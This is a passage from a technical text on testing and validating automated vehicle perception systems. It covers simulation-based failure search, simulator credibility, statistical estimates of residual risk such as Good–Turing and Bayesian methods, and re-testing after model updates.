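The developers write a grammar of permitted actors, surroundings and behaviours, so every generated scenario follows its rules. An evolutionary algorithm then combines these parts and favours scenarios in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes for no reason. Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system's detector consistently missed children and had trouble with short distances, unusual brightness and fog. The researchers grouped the failures by cause and tried several remedies.

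| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 more examples of children | collisions in scenarios that had always failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Training on 50 marked failures | confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

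They also made the requirements more exact, with explicit limits on visibility. The results are a useful illustration, but the sample is small. The 8% is two collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1% and 26%. The paper attributes the larger network's late braking to its extra 1.6 milliseconds of computing time. A car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time, so another cause seems more likely.

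The original detector had learned from photographs and was unreliable in CARLA even for adults, so some of its failures may come from the look of computer graphics. The additional examples of children came from a CARLA data set, so part of the improvement may come from learning how CARLA draws children. An admissibility test can't rule this out, because the simulator may render a plausible scenario badly. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) raise the same doubt about synthetic critical scenarios in general. They call the relation between such scenarios and real crashes and near-crashes unclear, and propose two metrics of similarity.

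### Generated worlds

In simulators such as CARLA, someone has to build every object. A generative world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change, and can produce new ones. Waymo (2026) announced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It generates matching camera and laser-scanner data. Engineers control it through the car's driving commands, the scene layout or a written description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

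Developers can use generated scenes to cover items on their list that no vehicle has ever encountered. But they still have to think of each item, and the scene must accurately reproduce the details that affect the system's performance. If a generated kangaroo glided along the road instead of hopping, Volvo's method would have estimated its distance correctly and passed the test.

Sun and colleagues say that generated scenes often look realistic while the road users behave implausibly, and that violations of physics become more common as a simulation gets longer. Waymo's later announcement describes a more efficient variant that simulates longer scenes while "maintaining high realism and fidelity", but gives no measurements to support this. Waymo says that simulations converted from real footage are the most realistic. These are also the easiest for developers to check, because they can be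 compared with the original recording, whereas developers have hardly anything to compare a simulated tornado with.

### Measuring how far to trust a simulator

Every result so far depends on the simulator, so developers also need evidence that the simulator represents the town accurately. It can differ from the town in the pictures it gives the detector, in the physics of tyres and brakes, in how people react to the shuttle, and in how often each situation occurs. These errors can make the shuttle look safer or more dangerous than it is. If rendered rain lacks reflections on the road, the detector may do better in simulation than it would in the town. If simulated pedestrians never step back, the shuttle may collide more often than it would in the town.

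The most direct check is to run the same encounter in reality and in simulation. Suppose developers reconstruct 200 recorded encounters. The detector missed 10 people in reality and misses 20 in the simulator, including 8 of the original 10. The simulator reproduces 80% of the real failures, but 12 of its 20 failures are false alarms. Developers could tolerate these false alarms in a search because they can check each one. The two real failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce are more serious, because a search in the simulator would not find them.

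Paired runs can also reduce the amount of real testing. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a statistical technique called control variates to estimate an average, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. They combine *n* paired runs with *k* additional runs in simulation only:

*μ̂* = *F̄* − *β* (*Ḡ*ₙ − *Ḡ*ₖ).

Here *F̄* is the average in the real runs, *Ḡ*ₙ the average in their simulated copies and *Ḡ*ₖ the average in the additional simulations. The factor *β* depends on how closely the simulated results follow the real ones.

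Suppose the shuttle averaged 2.0 metres from pedestrians in 100 real encounters. Simulated copies of those encounters average 2.3 metres, and 1,000 other simulated encounters average 2.5 metres. The 100 encounters were evidently a little closer than usual, so with *β* = 0.9 the developers correct the estimate to 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.18 metres. The simulator's distances are 30 centimetres too large, but this error cancels when the formula subtracts one simulated average from the other.

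What matters is the correlation *ρ* between the paired results. With the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate shrinks to

1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*n* + *k*)

of its value for the real runs alone. For a car at intersections, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between real drives and their reconstructions. With 781 additional simulations, 138 real runs gave the precision of 807. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator was almost useless. A learned correction raised it to 0.62. The paper says that matching the improved result would take 38% more real tests, but this seems to ignore the 50 paired runs spent on learning the correction. The variance fell by only 6%, which is worth about 6% more tests.

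The method assumes that all runs are independent samples from the conditions of use, but developers tend to collect interesting cases. It also estimates averages, and developers can learn little from an average distance of ten metres about the one encounter in 100,000 that ends in a collision. If the paired runs contain no collisions, developers cannot measure how well the simulator predicts them. Luo and colleagues leave extreme outcomes for future work.

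A high correlation between simulated and real results supports the simulator only in the conditions where the developers measured it. When the shuttle's developers add rain to the domain, they need new pairs of simulated and real tests in rain before they rely on simulated rain. They therefore have to establish the simulator's credibility step by step as they expand the domain.

### From a found failure to a new limit

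When the search finds the collision with the person in the grey coat, the developers first recreate the scene on a closed track, with a dummy and a low sun. If the shuttle stops in time, they have found a fault in the simulator. If it hits the dummy, they vary the coat and the height of the sun separately to find where the failure begins. Suppose the failure occurs only when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and in front of the camera.

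The scenario then becomes a permanent test for later versions of the detector, so the developers retrain on other pictures with low sun.

The failure also shows that glare matters, so the developers add it to their list of factors. They then need new tests of people in low sun, chosen without regard to whether the detector fails. If the detector passes 299 independent tests, they can claim a miss rate below 1% for the conditions sampled. They cannot calculate a rate from the search itself, because the algorithm selected cases that were close to failure.

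If retraining doesn't help, the developers can restrict the domain by keeping the shuttle in its depot when the sun is low along its route. They can find those times from a calendar. Under REAL's rules, any further failure in low sun then counts as spurious. The detector is no better, so the restriction protects people only if the shuttle stays in the depot at those times.

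## Estimating the risk that testing has left

When a search stops finding failures, the developers still don't know how many it has missed. ISO 21448 requires them to show that the residual risk meets a criterion, so they must estimate that risk from what they have observed. They can estimate how often the shuttle will meet a kind of situation that nobody has recorded, and how often it will fail for any reason.

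### The chance of meeting something new

Suppose the developers have recorded 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and sorted them into classes, adding a new one whenever an encounter fitted no existing class. The missing mass is the probability that the next encounter belongs to a class that has not yet occurred. The developers can estimate this probability from the classes that occurred only once.

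Imagine that the developers pick one of the 10,000 encounters at random and pretend that it has only just happened. It belongs to a new class if no other encounter shares its class. If this is true of 40 encounters, the probability is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate:

*G* = *K*₁ / *n*,

where *K*₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and *n* the number of observations.

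The algebra gives the same answer. A class with probability *pᵢ* stays unseen in *n* encounters with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

∑ *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.

The class occurs exactly once with probability *n* *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all classes and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of *G*:

∑ *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Matching terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *pᵢ*, which is almost 1 for rare classes. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also notes.

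A missing mass of 0.4% means that one encounter in 250 is with a person from an unseen class, or two a week if 500 people a week come close to the shuttle. The detector may still detect these people. If it misses one in ten of them, they add 0.04 percentage points to its overall miss rate. But the developers have no test results for these classes, so without further evidence they have to allow for the full 0.4 points.

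The estimate depends on how the developers define the classes. If they ignore clothing, fewer encounters look unique and the missing mass seems smaller, although the town is the same. The encounters must also be independent. If a single carnival parade supplied 30 of the 40 unique encounters, the developers would do better to count days or trips instead.

Developers can avoid classes if they can measure how similar two encounters are. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to this case. For each recorded encounter, the developers check whether any other lies within a chosen distance of it. If 120 of the 10,000 have no such neighbour, they estimate a 1.2% chance that the next encounter will be unlike everything recorded. They still have to choose the distance and the features to compare.

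### How far the estimate can be wrong

McAllester and Schapire showed in 2000 how to put confidence limits around the Good–Turing estimate. McAllester and Ortiz later proved a related inequality, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates in a study of errors in language models. For any distribution of classes, the probability that the missing mass *M* exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most

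*e*^(−ε²*n*).

With 10,000 encounters and a 5% risk of error, ε is √(ln 20 / 10,000), or 1.7 percentage points. This margin covers only the variation in the missing mass. The number of unique encounters, *K*₁, also varies by chance. A similar inequality limits that variation, because changing one encounter can change *K*₁ by at most two. If the developers allow a 2.5% risk of each kind of error, the two margins are 1.9 and 2.7 points. They can then guarantee only that the missing mass is below 5.0%, more than 12 times the estimate. Reducing the total margin to 0.4 points would take about 1.3 million encounters.

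The real error is probably much smaller. The guarantee has to hold for every possible town, including one with thousands of rare classes. Such a town would usually produce far more than 40 unique encounters. A count of 40 typically varies by about √40, or six, which suggests an error nearer to 0.1 points.

A better formula would not improve the guarantee much. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the best possible method has a worst-case squared error between 1/(4*n*) and 0.617/*n*. For 10,000 encounters, that is a typical error of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points in the worst case. The developers can therefore report 0.4% as an estimate, but a safety argument that needs a strict upper limit has to use a much higher figure.

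### Seeing every class at least once

In 2019, Florian Hauer and colleagues proposed a stricter test of whether recordings contain all types of driving scenario, based on the coupon collector's problem. This is the problem of how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture card in a series. If there are *N* equally common cards, the average is

*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*).

For the shuttle's 5,184 classes, that is about 47,000 encounters. But classes in a real town are not equally common, and nobody knows how many are missing from the list.

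The developers can make a weaker claim that needs neither number, by considering only classes above a chosen frequency *p*. There can be at most 1/*p* such classes, and each stays unseen with a probability of at most *e*^(−*pn*). To be sure with confidence 1 − δ that all of them have occurred, the developers need

*n* ≥ ln(1 / (*p*δ)) / *p*

independent encounters. For a frequency of 0.1% and 95% confidence, that is about 9,900. The 10,000 encounters are therefore enough to claim that every class with a frequency of at least 0.1% has occurred. For classes that make up one encounter in a million, the developers would need about 17 million.

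The recordings must also cover the variety within each class. De Gelder and colleagues had earlier proposed checking this by estimating the distribution of values such as how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. They judge whether they have enough recordings by how precise the estimate has become.

### When rare failures are very numerous

Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, objects that finding and fixing surprises may never make a system safe enough if the surprises have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, each kind of surprise is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that surprises are common overall.

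Two hypothetical detectors each miss one person in 10,000. The first misses people under ten conditions, each of which occurs once in 100,000 encounters. The second misses people under 10,000 conditions, each of which occurs once in 100 million. If the developers permanently correct each condition the first time it causes a miss, after a million encounters they will almost certainly have corrected all ten conditions in the first detector. In the second, they will have corrected about 100 of the 10,000, reducing its miss rate by 1%.

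Statisticians often describe a heavy tail by a power law, in which the number of classes with a frequency above *x* grows in proportion to *x*^(−α) as *x* gets smaller. The missing mass then shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−(1−α)). If α is 0.5, reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many encounters. If α is 0.8, it takes 100,000 times as many. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), no estimator's relative error can shrink faster than *n*^(−α/2) for such distributions, and the Good–Turing estimate essentially reaches this rate. The developers can thus estimate the missing mass reasonably well even when they can't collect enough encounters to reduce it much.

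Software testing finds frequent faults early, so later corrections take more testing and achieve less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system whose programmers corrected faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, but the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

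Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for the shuttle, but the developers can get some idea by plotting the Good–Turing estimate against the number of encounters. If the estimate falls from 4% to 0.4% while the recordings grow tenfold, the tail is light. If it falls only to 2%, they are unlikely to complete the list by recording more of the town.

### Failure-free distance

Developers can also estimate the failure rate directly, without dividing the town into classes. The calculation that gave 299 tests for a 1% limit also works for distance, if each kilometre counts as an independent test. A shuttle that fails with probability *p* in each kilometre completes *n* of them without failure with probability

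(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*pn*).

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A shuttle with a failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of completing *n* kilometres without failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, also lists failure-free requirements, but only for information.

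The rule gives enormous distances for rare events. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied it in 2016 to the fatality rate of American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that an automated vehicle would have to drive

ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Strigini (2021) translates this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 vehicles at 25 miles per hour.

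Simon Burton and Richard Hawkins made a similar calculation for Germany, using a benchmark of one event in 3.85 million kilometres. Multiplying that distance by ln 20 gives about 11.5 million kilometres (they print 11.6 million). Ten shuttles each driving 100 kilometres a day would take more than 31 years to cover it.

A single failure during testing raises the requirement from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or 435 million miles in the American case. Showing that a vehicle is better than human drivers requires even more miles, because developers must distinguish two similar rates. For a 20% improvement, the RAND study's figure is 4.97 billion miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

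### What the distance assumes

The calculation assumes a fixed system. If the developers retrain the detector halfway through, they have two shorter records, one for each version. They can combine the records only if they have reason to believe that the new detector is no worse.

The rule of three also assumes that the environment stays the same and that the test driving is representative of later use. Suppose the shuttle drives 300,000 kilometres without a collision, all in summer. The rule gives an upper limit of one collision in 100,000 kilometres for summer driving. If the winter rate were one in 5,000, the summer record would not show it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, add that a single test vehicle cannot practically sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate.

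The records must also show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can overrule a vehicle's driving software. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, four of them wrong: two unnecessary interventions and two missed hazards. A log that records only "four errors" could equally describe a monitor that missed four hazards. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

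Identifying the errors is also difficult. If the monitor makes the shuttle brake and nobody is hurt, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without braking, so the argument again depends on the simulator's credibility.

### From past driving to the next release

At each increment, developers must decide whether the shuttle can safely drive a certain additional distance. With Bayesian statistics, they can directly calculate the probability that it will. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible they consider each failure rate before seeing the driving record, and update it with the record.

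A flat prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After *n* kilometres without failure, the updated probability density for a rate λ is *n* *e*^(−*n*λ). The probability of *m* more kilometres without failure is then

∫ *e*^(−*m*λ) × *n* *e*^(−*n*λ) dλ = *n* / (*n* + *m*).

After 100,000 clean kilometres, the shuttle has only a 50% chance of completing another 100,000. The chance is 90% for the next 11,000 kilometres and 99% for the next 1,000. If the developers insist on 99%, they can increase the total distance by only about 1% at a time, and doubling it would take about 70 steps.

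If the probability of failure per kilometre can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a flat prior implies a 99% chance that the shuttle fails more than once per 100 kilometres on average. This is too pessimistic, since the developers would not have allowed such a shuttle onto the street. The calculation ignores the evidence they already have from verifying the brakes, testing the scanner and running thousands of simulations.

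### Conservative Bayesian inference

The earlier evidence is difficult to use because developers can rarely justify a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. They may be able to defend a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Conservative Bayesian inference requires only that statement and gives the result for the least favourable prior consistent with it.

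Let θ be the developers' confidence, before road testing, that the failure rate is at most ε. They want to show that it is at most *p*, a less demanding limit. If no failures occur, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above *p*. A system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to recognise, because it is the most likely to pass the test. After *n* miles without failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

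θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For 95% confidence, this requires approximately

*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND example, with a target ε 100 times safer than human drivers. They calculate the distances for prior confidences of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence in the target | Fatality-free miles needed |
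|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

With a prior confidence of about 50%, the method requires roughly as much driving as Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and the distance falls as prior confidence rises. Kalra and Paddock's 95% confidence describes how hard the test is for a bad vehicle to pass, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this vehicle is good. The last row shows the method's main weakness. A team that claims 95% confidence at the start needs no road tests, so the debate moves from the driving record to the prior.

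*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes possible sources of such prior confidence for a neural network, including formal verification of its resistance to small changes in the input. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest checking what share of similar past systems that passed similar verification proved free of safety faults after long use. For a new kind of machine-learning function, there may be few such systems.

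The method also cannot support a limit stricter than ε, however much failure-free driving is recorded, because the initial statement gives no information about rates below ε. It requires a lot more driving after a failure, too. With 90% prior confidence and one fatality, Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate that supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with about a billion under two standard priors. They also warn that the least favourable prior depends on the question. A prior that is cautious for judging whether the rate is below the limit can be too optimistic for estimating the expected rate, so developers have to find the worst case again for each claim.

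### Evidence from another town or season

Developers who extend the domain want some credit for earlier driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the vehicle needs no further driving to support the safety claim there. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million that were enough in the first city. The second city can require more miles because the assessor had 90% confidence in the safety target for the first city but has only the comparison for the second.

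*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to a vehicle that stays in one city from winter to summer. In its example, the assessor is 80% confident for each season that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it does no worse in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000 is 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. By the paper's estimate, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

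These confidence figures seem too high. The following prior meets every condition they state:

| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

With the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 84.7%, so 89.9% cannot be the worst case. More winter evidence eventually lowers the confidence. After 10,000 failure-free winter scenarios, it is about 76%, below the initial 80%. A failure-free winter record makes it more probable that the vehicle is one that never fails in winter, and under this prior such a vehicle is too dangerous in summer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same reversal and describe it as "too good to be true". Even a small doubt about the comparison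 therefore limits how much the old record can contribute, however long it is.

### Bootstrapping confidence

Developers can try to show that a vehicle is safe enough for the next period, rather than for its whole life, and then use the experience from that period to justify a longer one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Flight tests may include only about 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may eventually make 100 million or more. But the tests only have to support confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

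Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping confidence and express it mathematically. They start from the prior probability *P* that the system has no design faults that could cause an accident. They assume nothing about how often it would fail if it did have such faults, and calculate the worst case. After *T* kilometres without an accident, the worst-case probability of driving another *kT* kilometres without one depends only on *P* and *k*.

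The table compares the flat prior with the values of *P* that their method requires.

| Next distance, compared with the past | Probability of no accident, flat prior | *P* needed for 90% | *P* needed for 95% | *P* needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 83% | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 time | 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times | 17% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

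Developers with 82% prior confidence can double the total distance and still have 95% confidence in the next period, compared with 50% under a flat prior. In the last row, the required *P* is almost equal to the final confidence, so the past driving contributes almost nothing. Developers can take larger steps only because they trusted the system beforehand.

The growth of the fleet also matters, because more vehicles use up the permitted distance sooner. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, giving 120 vehicle-months. With *P* = 0.92, the developers have 95% confidence for the next 600. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use them. If the manufacturer adds ten vehicles a month, they last about ten months:

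5*t* + 5*t*² = 600, so *t* ≈ 10.5.

If an operator adds only three a month to its fleet for the first year, the period of sufficient confidence never falls below about 15 months. The operator can therefore control the risk by changing how fast the fleet grows.

The method relies on demanding assumptions. The vehicle and its use must not change, and one accident caused by the design reduces *P* to zero, because a faultless system could not have caused it. Most importantly, *P* must be substantial to begin with, which is hard to believe for a pedestrian detector because it always has some error rate. Bishop and colleagues consider a substantial *P* plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled place such as a factory or mine, but not for a consumer car on public roads. The shuttle is between these cases. Its scanner could stop it for any obstacle regardless of the detector's output,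 but the scanner may not work in heavy rain, and a child can still run out too close for the shuttle to stop.

For more complex systems, they suggest replacing "no faults" with "a failure rate below a small value *q*". This is easier to defend, but the predictions are then those for a system whose rate is exactly *q*, however long it drives without an accident. Developers who want better predictions need further evidence, for instance from simulation or verification.

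### How much doubt remains in the prior

Both methods depend on confidence that developers formed before release, and this confidence can be badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first control system had passed an expensive development process but was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

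Even a small doubt can dominate the calculated risk. Strigini (2025) takes a claim that a mission will end in an accident with a probability of one in ten million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong, in which case the probability might be one in 100. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Further evidence for the value of 10⁻⁷ itself would hardly change the result.

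Developers can reduce this figure with what Strigini calls a backup claim, a weaker claim that remains true if the main one fails. If other facts limit the risk to 10⁻⁴ even when the main argument is wrong, the total falls to about 10⁻⁵. For the shuttle, low speed could provide such a claim, because most collisions will happen at a speed that people survive even if the evidence about the detector is worthless. Accident-free operation under close supervision also reduces the doubt, because a system with a failure probability of one in 100 would probably have failed within a few hundred missions.

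### Near misses and extreme values

Because accidents are so rare, developers often look at near misses. They may count how often the shuttle passes within a metre of someone, or how often a safety driver takes over. Such events can provide useful numbers within weeks, but Bishop and colleagues note that it is difficult to establish how these indicators relate to accidents. Zhao, Salako and colleagues reject forecasts based on a decline in takeovers as evidence of safety, though they consider such forecasts useful for planning. Takeovers could also become rarer because the safety drivers have learned to trust the shuttle.

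Extreme value theory offers a mathematical way of getting from near misses to accidents. Developers fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to a distance of zero. Suppose the shuttle came within one metre of someone in 100 of 10,000 encounters, and in those cases it was 20 centimetres inside the limit on average. The standard formula for the collision probability is

*P* = 0.01 × (1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

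where σ (in metres) sets the scale and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. (When ξ is 0, the formula becomes 0.01 × *e*^(−1/σ).) The average of 20 centimetres fixes σ once the developers have chosen ξ. With only 100 close encounters, they can estimate ξ to within about ±0.2.

| ξ | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 in 780,000 encounters |
| 0 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5,800 |

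The same data are thus compatible with estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100, even if the method's main assumption holds. The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, which may be false for the shuttle. When the detector recognises someone, the shuttle slows down and may pass rather close. When it overlooks a person in reflective strips, the shuttle doesn't slow down. If all the near misses come from the first kind of encounter and all the collisions from the second, a curve fitted to the near misses can't predict the collisions. Developers therefore have to compare how near misses and collisions arise before they extrapolate from one to the other. An increase in near misses is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a low number is weak evidence that collisions are rare.

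## Re-testing after the model or the domain changes

The estimates of residual risk apply to one version of the detector in one town, and both will change. Suppose the developers want the shuttle to run when the sun is low, so they add pictures of people in low sun to the training data and retrain the detector. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, write that repeating large-scale road testing for every new version seems unaffordable. The developers therefore have to decide which tests to repeat and which results they can keep.

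### Negative flips

The developers run both detectors on the same 10,000 test cases, each with one pedestrian. The old detector misses 100 pedestrians and the new one misses 80.

| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Old detector finds the person** | 9,870 | 30 |
| **Old detector misses the person** | 50 | 50 |

The average has improved, but the new detector misses 30 people whom the old one found. Researchers call each of these a negative flip, and each of the 50 repaired cases a positive flip. The negative flip rate is

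*NFR* = cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong / all cases,

which is 0.3% here. The error rate falls by the difference between the two kinds of flip, 0.5% − 0.3% = 0.2 percentage points. It would fall by the same amount if the new detector had repaired 20 cases and lost none, so the developers can't see the flips in the averages.

Flips occur because training minimises the average error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this does not constrain what a model does with any particular sample. Many different parameter settings reach nearly the same average error but make different mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The last column is calculated from the other three.

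| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Twice as many training pictures | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| 1,000 categories instead of 500, tested on the original 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 3.70% |

In the first row, only the randomness of training changed, yet one picture in 16 went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. Extending a model's task can also make it worse at the original one. In the last row, the network became worse at the old categories after learning 500 new ones. Starting from the old model's parameters did not prevent such flips either.

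More recently, Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open language models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The new models got wrong between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions that the old models had answered correctly. As a share of all questions, which is how Yan and colleagues calculate the rate, this is 7.2% to 12.2%. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 365 answers became wrong although accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The old models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so some of the correct answers that were lost were probably lucky guesses. The figures show that the problem persists, but they can't be used to predict the rate for a pedestrian detector.

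Developers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on pictures the old one had classified correctly. For the network trained twice, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Averaging 16 networks cut negative flips to 1.70% but took roughly 16 times as much computation. Work on such methods continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), but none of these results removes the need to check for flips.

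The developers should look at all 30 lost cases individually. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the test cases, we would expect fewer than one among the 30 by chance. If there are 12, the new detector has become worse at detecting wheelchair users, and an improvement elsewhere doesn't compensate for that.

They should also check how each flip affects the shuttle as a whole. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, one extra missed picture delays braking by a tenth of a second, or half a metre at 18 km/h. They should not assume that the rest of the system usually absorbs such losses. *RAGFlip* (2026) covers question-answering systems in which a search component supplies passages to a language model. In one test, a new search component lost the relevant passages for 143 questions. The system had already answered 119 of them wrongly, and all 24 of its correct answers became wrong.

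### Using a test set more than once

Developers usually retrain more than once. Suppose they produce 32 detectors, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and test them all on the same 1,000 cases. Each detector will miss 20 people on average, but if their mistakes are independent, the best one will miss only about 11. The developers would choose that detector and report a miss rate of 1.1%, although its true rate is still 2% and it did better than the others only by chance.

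They can allow for this with a larger test set. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that calculates the necessary size and raises an alarm when developers have used a test set too often. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the formula used earlier for tests per cell. To measure accuracy to within ±ε for every one of *M* possible models, with a total risk of error δ, developers need

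*n* ≥ ln(2*M*/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled cases. If they fix all 32 models before testing, *M* is 32. If they design each model after learning whether the previous ones passed, *M* is much larger. The second model can take two forms, depending on the first result, the third can take four, and so on. Altogether there are 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion, models that the developers might submit, and the test set must be reliable for all of them.

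The table gives the sizes for a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence. The last column is based on the same reasoning, but for the shuttle's stricter criterion, a miss rate below 1% with no misses observed.

| Use of the test set | Accuracy within one point | Miss rate below 1%, no misses |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 18,400 | 299 |
| 32 models fixed in advance | 35,800 | 643 |
| 32 models, each chosen after earlier results | 129,000 | 2,506 |

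(In their basic formula, Renggli and colleagues have ln(1/δ) where this one has ln(2/δ), which limits the error in one direction only. That is enough to check that accuracy is not below a threshold, and it gives 15,000, 32,300 and 125,900 cases.)

Covering the 4.3 billion possible models takes only seven times as many cases as covering one, because the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Using a separate test set for each of the 32 models would take over 1.1 million cases. Developers can also reduce the number of cases by replacing the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, every earlier result is a failure, so only one history of results is possible, and 35,800 cases are enough.

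This calculation assumes that the developers learn only whether the detector passed or failed each test. It no longer holds if they see the score or study the missed pedestrians. But they have to study missed pedestrians to improve the detector, so they can use one set for that and keep another locked away, preferably with different people in charge of it. Once the locked set has reached its limit, they can use it for development and collect a new one.

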